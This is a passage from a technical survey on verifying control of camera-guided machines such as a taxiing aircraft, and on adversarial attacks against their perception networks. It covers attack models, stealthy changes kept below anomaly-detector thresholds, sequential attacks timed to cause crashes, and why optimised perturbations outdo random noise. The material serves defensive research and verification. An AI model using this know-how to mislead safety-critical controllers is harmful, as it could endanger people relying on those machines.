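The guarantee is of little use if the enlarged set extends into a wall, and more useful where there is space beyond the edge of the original set. For example, Boeing requires an aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the runway centreline, but one that exceeds this by a metre is still well inside the runway. When the error becomes small again, the condition also brings the state back towards the original set. At a wall, an engineer could shrink the safe set beforehand so that the enlarged set ends at the surface, but would need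 to know δ to decide how much to shrink it. Nanayakkara and colleagues make the same point. An engineer can build the filter without an error bound, but needs one to calculate which set the filter protects. Under attack, that bound must cover the error the attack causes.

They also criticise the measurement-robust form because it may not exist even for a machine that has an ordinary barrier function. Theirs always exists for such a machine if the inputs have no limit. The taxiing aircraft can't steer by more than 12 degrees, so it doesn't meet this condition. In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Das, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) adapt the robust form while the machine is running to make it less cautious and less likely to leave the filter without an input.

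### When no input suits every possible state

The premise that a permitted input exists gets less attention than the one about the error. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada took it up in a later paper, *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (2026). One of their examples is a machine on a line whose safe positions run from −1 to 1. It drifts away from the centre at a speed equal to its position x unless the input u corrects it, so the rate of change of x is x + u. With h = 1 − x² and α = 1, the barrier condition is

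−2x (x + u) + 1 − x² ≥ 0

Suppose the estimate is 0 and the error could be as large as 0.8. The condition requires u to be at most −0.575 if the machine is really at 0.8 and at least 0.575 if it is at −0.8, so no input satisfies it in both cases. The filter therefore fails at the centre of the safe set, the point that looks safest. For this barrier function, it fails there when the possible error exceeds about 0.58. Once the possible error reaches 1, no choice of α helps, because the machine may be at either edge of the safe set and the two edges need opposite corrections.

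In the paper's other main example, the error can be as large as 0.5 in each of two quantities, and only part of the safe set has no permitted input. Simulated runs from several starting points still ended up in that part, even though they used a method that finds a permitted input whenever one exists.

They solve this with additional barrier functions that keep the machine where the input pushes h in the same direction for every state it could be in. A strong enough input in that direction is then safe for all of those states. One extra barrier is enough in their example, but other cases may need more, because each new barrier also needs a permitted input. The method guarantees a permitted input for any level of uncertainty, but it still assumes that the set of possible states contains the true one. It also assumes a single control input of unlimited size.

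*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) instead constructs the safe set so that the machine can remain in it. Many implementations, including those of Dean and colleagues and of Yun and Azizan, take the simpler approach of letting the software violate the barrier condition, at a heavy penalty, when it can't find a suitable input. The machine then always receives a command, but it has no safety guarantee while the condition is violated.

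### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Barrier methods need someone to find a suitable h. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* instead computes which states can lead to failure. It treats the problem as a game between the controller, which tries to keep the machine safe, and an opponent that picks the worst disturbances.

The calculation starts with a function l(x) that is positive for safe states and zero or negative for failures. For the taxiing aircraft, l can be 10 − |p|, the distance to the runway's edge. The *value* V(x, t) is the smallest l that will occur from time t onwards, if both sides play as well as possible from state x. At the final time V equals l, and software works backwards from there in small steps:

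V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and the value at the next state

where the controller picks the input that makes the next value as large as possible and the opponent then picks the disturbance that makes it as small as possible. As the steps become shorter, this turns into a differential equation that carries the names of Hamilton and Jacobi. The states with V ≤ 0 at the start form the *backward reachable tube*, the states from which the opponent can force a failure. Everything outside it is safe.

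This game assumes that the controller sees the true state. Lin and colleagues removed that assumption with a method called RoVer-CoRe. They fix the controller in advance and let the opponent choose the disturbance and, at each moment, any estimation error e within given limits. The controller responds to x + e as though it were the true state. If V is still positive, no sequence of errors within those limits can cause a failure, whether the errors come from glare or an attacker.

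They applied this to the taxiing aircraft with the usual controller, starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead. They chose limits on position and heading error that covered a given share of a network's errors on a test set of simulated runway images. With limits that covered 99.68% of these errors, they verified that the aircraft would stay on the runway for 20 seconds, but with limits that covered 99.7%, the same controller was unsafe.

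A hand calculation shows roughly where the boundary lies. If both estimates are off by constant amounts, e_p metres and e_θ degrees, the aircraft settles parallel to the centreline at the position where the steering formula gives zero:

0.74 (p + e_p) + 0.44 e_θ = 0

The aircraft's distance from the centreline is then |e_p + 0.59 e_θ|. Errors of 7 metres in position and 5 degrees in heading put it at the edge of the runway. The worst errors in the full calculation also have both components at their limits.

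The 99.68% figure is the share of test images whose errors fell within the verified limits, not the probability that a run is safe. At ten pictures a second, a 20-second run has 200 pictures. If their errors resembled those in the test set, about one picture in every run or two would fall outside the limits. The aircraft takes seconds to drift off course, so one bad estimate hardly matters, and an ordinary run would very probably be safe. Even without an attacker, though, the errors would often differ from those in the test set, and an attacker could push them outside the limits in picture after picture. The verification covers any pattern of errors within the limits, but those limits come from ordinary images.

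For the limits that covered 99.7%, Lin and colleagues found other values of the controller's two gains that also kept the aircraft safe, so a designer can get some of the tolerance to error from the controller without improving perception.

The second case study shows why random testing is a poor substitute for reachability analysis. A simulated rover drives among obstacles in the dark, and its possible position error grows by 0.1 metres per second until it switches on its headlights. For each starting state, the study recorded the worst outcome of 10,000 simulations with random errors. The simulations missed many states from which the reachability calculation found a collision, because random errors tend to cancel out over time, while a damaging sequence has to push the same way repeatedly.

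The main drawback is the computation the grid requires. The taxiing calculation covered about a million combinations of three quantities and took at most 2 seconds on a graphics processor. Each further quantity multiplies the number of combinations by about a hundred, so the method doesn't scale to machines with many state variables, and certainly not to a grid over images.

### Verifying the network together with the camera

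Other verification software avoids the grid by enclosing the reachable sets in simple shapes such as boxes. Forward analysis computes one box per step from the starting states, and the machine is safe if no box touches the unsafe states. But each box is a little too large, and the excess accumulates. In a test by Lin and colleagues, a popular tool of this type marked a region of the state space as potentially unsafe that was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the region their grid method marked.

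In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) compute one set of states forward from the starting states for most of the run and another backward from the unsafe states for the last few steps, then check that the two sets don't meet. This method proved that a car model avoids the unsafe states over 50 steps between 4 and 7 times as fast as forward analysis alone, but it took about three times as long on their easiest benchmark. The benchmarks allow disturbances to the machine's motion but give the network the exact state, so the analysis assumes an estimation error of zero.

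To include a camera in the analysis, researchers replace it with a *surrogate*, a second network that generates an image from a state. The verifier can then follow a set of states through the surrogate to a set of images, through the controller to a set of control inputs, and through the dynamics to the next set of states. Because the verifier accounts for every image the surrogate can generate from those states, researchers don't have to assume a bound on the estimation error. They assume instead that the real camera only produces images from this set.

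Katz and colleagues did this for the taxiing aircraft using a surrogate with two extra inputs that varied the images from the same state. Those inputs had no physical meaning, so it is hard to tell which conditions the proof covers. In their study of stochastic world models, Akinwande and colleagues trained surrogates whose extra inputs represent physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. They also built a verifier that combines a search for failures with forward and backward analysis, and tested it on a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

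With an existing greyscale surrogate, the verifier proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided. With one of the new surrogates, which generates colour images, the verifier proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided, nearly all of which it had not yet analysed. For the colour version, the researchers replaced the benchmark's original perception network with a simpler one to make verification easier. The simpler network misjudged distances by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17 for the original, so a network that is easier to verify may be less suitable for driving.

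All of these results are about the surrogate. Akinwande and colleagues found that images from the new surrogates resemble held-out simulator images more closely than images from the old ones do, but they state that no formal guarantee connects the surrogate to the camera it replaces. A cell the verifier has proved safe could still contain a failure if the real camera delivers an image that the surrogate never generates and the network misreads it.

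An attacker supplies such images. In the older taxiing surrogate, four numbers determine each image, two for the state and two for the variety. An attacker can change 128 grey values independently, and the surrogate could generate almost none of the resulting images. In principle, a verifier could expand the surrogate's set of output images to include every small change to every pixel, then carry the larger set through the rest of the calculation. The braking results don't include this step, so they cover changes in lighting within the chosen ranges but not altered pixels. GUARDIAN, the method of Rober and colleagues, does account for the attacker, but it computes its error bounds while the machine is running.

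## Models of the attacker

An attacker who can feed a network any image can make it return almost any estimate, so an error bound that accounts for attacks must assume a limit on what the attacker can do. An *attack model* defines that limit by specifying what the attacker can change, by how much, and when, as well as what the attacker knows about the machine and wants to achieve.

In the attack that Rober and colleagues ran on the taxiing aircraft, the attacker knew the network's structure and internal numbers, which researchers call *white-box* access, and used changes of at most 0.021 per grey value to pull the estimate towards a chosen false state. If Δy is the change to the observation, the limit on its size is

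|Δy_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The *attack budget* ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any one component of an observation. The measurement-robust filters described earlier use ε for a different quantity, a limit on the estimation error in metres or degrees.

### Telling an attack from noise, a fault or an unfamiliar scene

Wang, Huang and colleagues list sensing noise, transient faults, environmental interference and malicious attacks as separate sources of uncertainty in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*. For the taxiing aircraft, noise could be the grain in a picture taken in dim light, and a fault could be a row of dead pixels. A snow-covered runway would be a scene that the camera records correctly but that was absent from the network's training data. An attacker chooses a change to the sensor input for its effect on the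 aircraft, and can wait to make it until the aircraft is near the runway's edge.

The cause of an error can't be identified from the estimate alone. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that quite different ways of disturbing a sensor lead to similar symptoms, such as missed or misplaced objects. A worst-case proof doesn't depend on the cause. Wang and colleagues, for example, ask whether a machine stays safe when the observation error is below some size, regardless of whether an attack or the environment caused it. A probabilistic bound, however, assumes that nobody is choosing the images.

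### Five common models

In the taxiing attack, the attacker can make **a small change to every pixel**. This is the model that most verification software handles. Some researchers instead limit the overall size of the change. For example, *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all 128 grey values change by 0.021, that square root is 0.24. An attacker with an overall limit of 0.24 could make the same change, or could change a single pixel by 0.24. A guarantee for one kind of limit therefore doesn't necessarily hold for the other at the same number. Neither limit covers an attacker who changes a few pixels completely.

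In the **visible patch or object** model, the attacker places something in the scene, subject to limits on its position and size. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri give stickers on traffic signs as an example in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), the attacker puts a fixed pattern on a car. As the viewing angle changes, a following car's software makes a growing error in the patterned car's position, until that car seems to be cutting in and the following car brakes. The pattern may turn a pixel from black to white, so a guarantee for small ε doesn't cover it. But this model leaves out faint changes to the rest of the image, and an attacker who paints a pattern in advance can't adjust it during the run.

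**Arbitrary values on some of the sensors.** The attacker completely controls a known number of sensors and cannot affect the others. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) represents this with a matrix that selects the sensors the attacker can manipulate, which can be all of them. If enough sensors are uncompromised, software can recover the true state from them. However, the assumed number of compromised sensors may be too low, because an attacker who finds a flaw in one sensor may well find it in every sensor of the same make. The model is also of little use for a machine like the taxiing aircraft, whose only sensor is one camera.

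**Replacement of every measurement.** Many estimators predict what each sensor should report, then correct the estimate using the *innovation*, the difference between the report and the prediction. An *anomaly detector* raises an alarm when the innovation is too large. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker can replace all measurements with any values that avoid the alarm. If the estimator predicts a position of 2 metres and the alarm threshold is 0.5 metres, the attacker can report anything from 1.5 to 2.5 metres, wherever the machine really is. The attacker needs to know the prediction, but the paper cites a result that someone with a model of the machine and access to its measurements can work it out. This attacker model excludes attackers who are willing to trigger an alarm, perhaps because the machine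 will crash before anyone can respond.

**A falsified but realistic scene.** *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) lets the attacker replace the camera's image with the one it would have taken from another state. If the taxiing aircraft is 6 metres off the centreline, the attacker could send the picture from an aircraft on the centreline. The network then returns zero. Even a perfect network would do so, because zero is correct for the picture it received, so making the network less sensitive to small changes doesn't help. To stay hidden, the attacker must keep the false pictures consistent with one another over time and with the machine's other sensors, and may have to falsify those sensors' readings too. Some studies, such as *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception* (2025), exclude such attackers because they are so powerful. The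 model doesn't cover attackers who can only change the scene, or who can alter an image slightly but can't replace it.

| Model | What limits the attacker | What the attacker needs access to | What the model leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to every pixel | The budget ε | The image, usually after the camera has taken it | Large changes to a few pixels, and false scenes |
| Visible patch or object | Its place and size | The scene in front of the camera | Faint changes elsewhere in the image |
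| Arbitrary values on some sensors | The number of sensors | Those sensors or their connections | A flaw that all the sensors share |
| Replacement of every measurement | The alarm threshold | Every measurement on its way to the estimator | Attackers who accept an alarm |
| Falsified scene | The need to look real and consistent | The image stream, and often other sensors | Attackers who can't replace whole images |

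Studies can also combine these limits. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), which covers cars that share what they perceive, the attacker moves another vehicle's apparent position by no more than 0.5 metres per frame in order to stay below an anomaly detector's threshold.

### Access to real sensors

Khazraei and colleagues doubt that anyone could falsify a whole image from outside the machine, for example by shining light into a sensor. They expect the attacker to change the camera's software or intercept its connection to the controller. To show that this is possible, they cite attacks on Hyundai's Gen5W system and Tesla's Model 3 in which people installed their own firmware, and attacks on the Tesla Model S that sent false messages through compromised drivers (the software that connects devices to a computer). These cases show that outsiders have got into the software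 of production cars, but not that anyone has used such access to mislead a neural network that steers.

Satellite-navigation spoofing needs no such access, because the attacker sends false radio signals to the receiver. *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), includes it among the main attacks on self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. A satellite receiver normally works out its position from signal timing, without a neural network. Cases of spoofed ships and aircraft are therefore evidence that attackers can falsify a sensor's readings from a distance and that a controller will act on them, but not that a slightly altered image would mislead a network. Spoofing is better described by the model in which the attacker can give some sensors arbitrary values than by the model that limits changes to a small ε.

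Lopez Pellicer and colleagues consider defences against satellite spoofing relatively mature, but they think the move towards cars that rely on cameras alone creates a new kind of weakness.

### How testers look for a worst case

The usual method is *projected gradient descent*. It calculates how each pixel affects the attacker's objective, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attacker, cuts back any change larger than ε, and repeats. The resulting image is harmful but not necessarily the most harmful one, so a machine that passes such a test may still fail against a better search.

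The calculation requires white-box access. An attacker without it can design the change on a *surrogate*, a different network for the same task, and hope that it also works on the target, an approach *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* allows. The attacker can also alter one quantity at a time and observe the effect. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* does this with two trials per quantity in each round, so a taxiing image with 128 grey values would require 256 trials per round.

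Even with full access, an attacker who wants to respond to each of the taxiing aircraft's pictures has a tenth of a second to search for an attack. *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that learn a model of their surroundings from images, lists the computation needed to search over every pixel in every frame as one of its main obstacles.

Many studies nevertheless assume an attacker who knows nearly everything. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* describes the access its attack needs as common and easy to obtain in the real world, which seems to understate the difficulty. Khazraei and colleagues justify the assumption better by arguing that designers should know the worst a well-informed attacker could do. A defence that works against that attacker also works against one who knows less.

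### What the attacker is trying to achieve

*Optimal Myopic Attacks on Nonlinear Estimation* (Hallyburton, Khazraei and Pajic, 2022) defines objectives for an attacker who plans one step at a time. The attacker may want to maximize the estimation error at the current step, bring the estimate close to a chosen false state, or bring the true state close to a chosen target. The last objective is usually the one that matters for safety, and it is the hardest to work out because it depends on how the controller and the machine will respond to the false estimate.

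Inducing a chosen false state estimate can be a practical way to drive a system into an unsafe state. In another experiment by Rober and colleagues, a simulated vehicle followed a roughly circular path inside a 10-by-10-metre square and estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. The attack pulled the estimate towards the centre of the circle, so the controller steered outwards to compensate and the vehicle drifted towards the edge of the square.

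The largest error at a given step can even be harmless. Take the earlier filter that stops a robot at an estimated 0.5 metres from a wall, and suppose the robot is now 2 metres away. Ordinary noise has made the estimate 0.3 metres too small, so the software expects a reading of 1.7 metres. It rejects any reading more than 1 metre from that, and otherwise accepts the reading as its new estimate. The attacker can therefore move the estimate to anything between 0.7 and 2.7 metres:

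- An estimate of 0.7 metres has an error of 1.3 metres, the largest available. If the attacker keeps the error at that size, the robot stops 1.8 metres from the wall.
- An estimate of 2.7 metres has an error of only 0.7 metres. If the attacker keeps the error at that size, the robot hits the wall, because the estimate would still be 0.7 metres on contact and the filter waits for 0.5.

The largest error can be harmless if it has the wrong sign, so an attacker who wants to cause a crash will accept a smaller error with the right sign. Hallyburton and colleagues acknowledge that a fully general attacker could accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain, but they restrict the attacker to planning one step ahead because longer plans are hard to formalise and to compute in time.

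In most studies of reinforcement learning, where a network learns to act by collecting a numerical reward, the attacker tries to minimize the total reward. This is convenient for comparing attacks, but a robot that walks slowly also earns a small reward, so a large drop doesn't necessarily mean that the robot became unsafe.

### When the attacker acts

*Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Ma, Sharp and colleagues, 2020) shows how much planning can matter to an attacker. A forward collision warning system shows the driver a red light when the car ahead is too close. It uses a *Kalman filter*, an estimator that combines a prediction with each new measurement, here from a camera and a radar. The attacker could change only the camera's measurements of distance and speed, by a limited amount, and had to leave the warning light as it was until a chosen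 moment. An attacker who planned ahead and started 25 steps (1.25 seconds) before that moment could make the light show the wrong colour, but the attack failed without this planning.

The filter carries its past estimates forward and responds only partly to any one measurement, so the attacker has to shift the estimate gradually before the moment when the error matters. In simulated driving, the wrong lights led a distracted driver to crash. Ma and colleagues altered the measurements directly and left finding images that would produce them to later work, so their result shows what a sequence of false measurements can do but not how easily an attacker could create one.

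Zhang and colleagues find a similar pattern in attacks on *lidar*, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A false car directly in front of the victim would make it brake at once, but creating one closer than 5 metres is difficult with modern sensors. A false car moving at medium range is easier to create. The tracking software follows it from frame to frame, the prediction software extrapolates its path into the victim's, and the victim brakes hard. The same survey notes that fooling one component may not harm the whole system, because later components can filter out the error.

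An attacker with a linear model of the machine can plan a sequence of perturbations almost by formula. If a change w(t) at step t adds h(T − t) × w(t) to a state variable at a later step T, the attacker maximizes that variable by using the full budget at every step and giving w(t) the same sign as h(T − t). *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) uses this rule against a neural controller. The rule ignores some effects of the network, so it may miss the worst sequence, but the paper still found the attack extremely strong.

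Some attackers cannot act at every step. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their surroundings, includes attackers who alter only every n-th frame because they lack the computing power, bandwidth or opportunity to alter more. Because these agents remember earlier frames, their memory might dilute a brief disturbance, which *CIVA* counts among the attacker's difficulties, or carry it forward and amplify it, which *ARB4WM* tests for. In *TCRL* (2026), the size of the attacker's last change instead determines how large the next one may be, and this limit can rise over time.

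*Zero-One Attack* (Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024) considers attacks on the moment at which the controller runs. A computer may run the controller once every period, but not at exactly the same point in each one. The attacker can shift that point within limits and make small changes to the observed state, with no restriction on how often it acts. The paper tests the attack on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, protected by the strongest defence then available. Changing the observations alone degraded the robot's performance 195% more than the best earlier attack did, and changing the timing as well raised that figure to 522%.

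### How large a budget to assume

A guarantee for a budget ε means that the machine is safe if no component of the observation changes by more than ε. It does not cover larger changes, so anyone relying on it has to explain why the attacker would stay within ε.

The traditional reason for limiting the size of an attacker's changes is that people would notice larger ones. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* uses its limit to make the changes imperceptible, and *CIVA* is designed to keep its images visually close to the originals. This makes sense when a person looks at the images. But nobody watches the grid of 128 grey values that the taxiing network receives while the aircraft is moving, so human eyesight is a poor guide to how much an attacker could change without being detected.

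An anomaly detector gives a firmer reason for a limit on the attacker, such as the 0.5 metres per frame for cars that share what they perceive. But that limit depends on the detector's threshold, and engineers who raise the threshold to avoid false alarms let the attacker make larger changes. Ma and colleagues also exclude physically implausible values. They allow any distance from 0 to 75 metres and any speed up to 30 metres per second in either direction, which rules out little beyond absurd readings.

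Khazraei and colleagues reject a small fixed limit ε on the changes made by attackers who control the sensor. Such an attacker has no reason to keep the changes small, and work on undetected attacks suggests that the changes should grow gradually over time. For example, an attacker who can install firmware on a camera can exceed a limit of 0.021. This is a serious objection to reading ε as a description of what real attackers do.

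It is often more useful to find how large a change the machine can tolerate than to guess what an attacker will do. Wang and colleagues split this into two problems. An engineer first finds the largest estimation error at which the controller still keeps the machine safe, and then the largest change to the image that keeps the estimation error below that value. They suggest solving the second problem by bisection, which halves the range of possible limits with each trial. Someone still has to judge whether real attackers can exceed the resulting limit.

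Rober and colleagues assume that ε, the limit on how much an attacker can change the image, is known, and their safety guarantee depends on it. Older guarantees assume a limit on the estimation error instead. A limit on the image change is easier to work with because software can calculate how a change of size ε affects the estimate for each image. But an attacker who exceeds ε invalidates this guarantee, just as an estimation error larger than assumed invalidates the older ones.

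### The least noise that causes a failure

For some controllers, software can calculate exactly how large an observation error must be before failure becomes possible. *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (Krish, Mata and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for networks that choose from a short list of actions, such as steering left or right. The method builds a tree of everything the machine could do from a given starting state. At each step, the action the network would choose anyway requires no change to the observation. For every other action, verification software finds the smallest change that would make the network choose it. Each path through the tree is then scored by the largest change it needs at any single step.

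The program always extends the unexplored branch that needs the least noise, measured by the largest change at any step so far. Suppose one path to a crash needs a change of 0.5% and then 0.9%, and another needs 0.7% and then 0.2%. The program follows the 0.5% branch first, but the next step needs 0.9%, so it switches to the 0.7% branch, which leads to a crash with no change above 0.7%. By the time it reaches a failure, it has explored every branch that needs less noise, so no smaller noise level can cause a failure from that starting state within the number of steps considered. If the program stops early, the level it has reached is still a proven lower limit on the noise needed to cause a failure.

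Krish and colleagues applied the method to four simulated systems and measured the noise as a share of each variable's full range. The smallest amounts that caused a failure were:

- 0.6% for a network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, or about 385 feet in the distance to the other aircraft.
- 7.2% for an aircraft that has to rejoin a formation without coming too close to the leader.
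- 1.6% for a cart that balances a pole.
- 0.1% for a spacecraft landing on the moon.

The paper's abstract reports failures from deviations under 1%, but only two of the four systems failed at deviations that small. Noise at a single step was not enough to cause a failure in any of the experiments. Failures usually required noise in more than three quarters of the steps for the collision-avoidance and formation systems, and in fewer than half for the other two. The results also show which measurements need the most protection. In the collision-avoidance system, an error of about 5 degrees in the direction to the other aircraft, or 1.4% of that input's range, could cause a collision even when every other input was correct.

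The exact answer can also be used to check how good other attacks are. One attack trained a second network to choose the changes. On the cart, it first succeeded at 1.65% noise, very close to the true minimum, and needed 2.5% to succeed every time. Two older attacks that look for the best moments to act first succeeded at 13.2% and 14.7%. A tester who tried only those two might have concluded that the cart was safe at 10% noise, more than six times the level at which it can fail.

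The number of possible paths grows quickly with the number of actions and steps, and the method can't handle a controller that chooses from a continuous range, like the taxiing aircraft's steering. Krish and colleagues took the noise they had found for the formation task and replayed it on a version with continuous control. The aircraft came close to the collision distance but did not collide in any run. The minimum over all starting states is also less certain than the minimum for a single starting state, because the program can only sample the starting states.

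The networks in these tests take distances, angles and speeds directly as inputs, so the noise represents an estimation error. The 385 feet is an error in the distance given to the collision-avoidance network. If that distance came from a camera, the attacker would have to change the image in a way that causes a 385-foot error, and the tree search does not calculate how small that change could be.

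## Why chosen perturbations cause larger errors than random noise

The attack budget ε limits how much each pixel can change, but the effect on the estimate depends mostly on how the changes are arranged. An estimator that only adds its inputs shows why.

### Noise cancels, an attack adds up

Suppose an estimator multiplies each of n grey values by the same weight w and adds the results. If the values change by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the estimate changes by

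w (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ)

With ordinary noise, let each change be independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε. Some changes are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. Each has a variance of ε²/3, and the variances of independent quantities add up, so the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of w ε √(n/3). An engineer who allows for three standard deviations gets a noise bound of

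3 w ε √(n/3) = w ε √(3n)

An attacker makes every change as large as possible and gives them all the same sign, so none cancel and the error is w ε n. This is √(n/3) times the noise bound.

The attack exceeds the noise bound by a factor of about 6.5 for the 128 grey values of the taxiing aircraft. The factor is 224 for the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for larger networks.

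For example, if w is 1 metre per unit of brightness (an invented figure) and ε is 0.021, the noise bound for 128 values is 0.41 metres, while the attack causes an error of 2.69 metres. By Hoeffding's inequality, random noise has less than a 1 in 8 million chance of pushing the estimate even half as far in the attacker's direction. Testing with random noise would therefore support a nominal error bound of half a metre, but an attacker limited to the same ε could cause an error more than five times as large.

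In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this argument to explain why tiny changes fool image classifiers. Their version allows weights of either sign. The attacker brightens pixels with positive weights and darkens pixels with negative weights, so every product still has the same sign. They concluded that the effect of an attack grows in proportion to n.

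Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected this. Engineers usually start training with smaller weights when a neuron has more inputs, typically in proportion to 1/√n, so the effect of an attack grows only with √n. The effect of noise then doesn't grow at all:

| Size of each weight | Error from noise | Error from an attack |
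|---|---|---|
| The same for any n | Grows with √n | Grows with n |
| Proportional to 1/√n | Stays the same | Grows with √n |
| Proportional to 1/n, as in an average | Shrinks with 1/√n | Stays the same |

The ratio between attack and noise is √(n/3) in every row, because the weight multiplies both.

### Where real networks depart from the formula

The formula assumes equal weights. If the weights differ, the attack moves the estimate by ε times the sum of their absolute values, while the standard deviation of the noise is ε times √(sum of their squares / 3). The ratio of the attack's shift to this standard deviation is largest when all the weights are equally large. If only 12 of the 128 grey values affect the estimate, all equally, the attack moves it by only twice the noise bound, and if only one value affects it, the attack can't exceed the bound.

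Real disturbances often aren't independent across pixels either. Glare or a shadow changes many neighbouring pixels together, so the changes don't cancel, and if their pattern happens to match the network's weights, they can cause errors as large as an attack would. This may partly explain why dim light and the aircraft's own shadow caused so many failures in the taxiing tests by Fremont and colleagues.

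The taxiing network also has two outputs, each with its own sensitivity to every pixel, so a single pattern of changes usually isn't the worst for both. An attacker trying to change the steering would choose the pattern that most changes 0.74 p̂ + 0.44 θ̂, even if another pattern would cause a larger error in position.

For very small input changes, a neural network behaves almost like a weighted sum, with the slope of the output with respect to each pixel in place of the weight. Goodfellow and colleagues used this approximation in the *fast gradient sign method*, which computes all the slopes once and changes every pixel by ε in the direction of its slope. Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and recomputes the slopes after each one, because they change as the image changes.

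Researchers disagree about how far the linear explanation holds. In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the slopes at the original image predicted most of the damage. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were not linear along the line from an image to its attacked version, and that their slopes changed more often in that direction than in random ones. But a function made of many short linear pieces can still rise at a fairly steady rate, so both findings can be true.

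The role of image size is also unsettled. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same pictures to several resolutions and trained classifiers on each. Attacks became easier as the resolution rose. Forcing a particular wrong answer took only slightly more distortion than forcing any wrong answer, and this difference also shrank at higher resolutions. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of large images or the design of the networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also attributes the problem to high dimension, but argues that the relevant dimension, unlike the number of pixels, can be reduced by training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues likewise found that the dependence on image size weakened, and eventually vanished, when they penalised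 steep slopes strongly enough during training. So √(n/3) is a reasonable first guess for an ordinary network but a poor one for a network trained to resist attacks.

### Noise and attacks on trained networks

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared random changes to an input with the worst-case change, which is the smallest that alters a classifier's answer. They measured size by the square root of the summed squares. For an input with n values, they proved that a change in a random direction must be roughly √n times as large as the worst-case change to alter the answer. The result also holds for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between two answers is nearly flat. An attacker who can only combine m randomly chosen patterns needs a change √(n/m) times the worst case, which is only 10 times when m is 1% of n. On four trained networks, the average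 measured size was within 10% of this prediction. An attacker with poor control over the image may therefore still need a much smaller change than random noise would.

The gap makes random testing a bad way to find weaknesses. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried 2,000 random changes on each image for which they had found a successful attack. The changes were up to ten times as large as the attack. At least one random change succeeded on only 2.5% and 1.4% of the images for two standard networks with 224 by 224 colour images, compared with about 41% for small networks with 32 by 32 colour images. This fits the theory that random changes are less likely to reveal the weakness in larger images, although the networks and tasks also differed.

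Training on noisy images doesn't remove the weakness. A network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits got 89.4% of attacked images wrong. A similar network trained with uniform noise of the same size as the attack got 90.4% wrong. Training on attacked images brought the figure down to 17.9%.

These experiments used classifiers, which give one of a few answers, whereas an estimator gives a number, so evidence from robots is more relevant. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) attacked LeWorldModel, which plans a simulated robot's movements from 224-by-224-pixel images. In one task, the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. LeWorldModel compresses each image into 192 numbers, and the researchers trained a separate network to read the block's position from them, with a typical error of 1.2 pixels.

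Uniform noise of up to 8/255 of the brightness range moved this reading by less than a pixel. With changes limited to 4/255, an attacker tried to move it to a false position 17 pixels away, and in 73% of scenes the reading ended up closer to the false position than to the true one. At 8/255, this happened in 98% of scenes. When the attacker altered the camera images during the task by up to 4/255, the robot's success rate fell from 87% to 35%, while noise of up to 8/255 made no difference. These results are close to a worst case because the attacker knew the network's weights and could produce a picture of the false scene. *BadWAM* (2026) made the same kind of comparison on other robot control models and also found that optimised attacks consistently did more harm than random changes within the same limit.

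### The same budget does different harm in different places

The number of pixels is not the only thing that sets the size of the error. A change of the same size can matter a great deal in one state and hardly at all in another, even with a single sensor reading. Rober and colleagues tested this with a machine on a line whose safe positions x run from −1 to 1. Its sensor delivers

y = (1/4) log((x + 3) / (1 − x))

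and the estimator recovers the position with the inverse

x̂ = 4 / (1 + e^(−4y)) − 3

which is exactly right when nobody alters the reading. (The paper prints the sensor formula with the fraction upside down, which reverses the sign of y and doesn't match its own inverse. The version here does match.)

Suppose the attacker can change the reading by up to ε = 0.1. At x = −0.95 the true reading is 0.0125. The attacker raises it to 0.1125, and the estimate becomes −0.56, an error of 0.39. At x = 0.95 the true reading is 1.092. Raising it by 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.966 and lowering it gives 0.926, so the error is about 0.02 either way.

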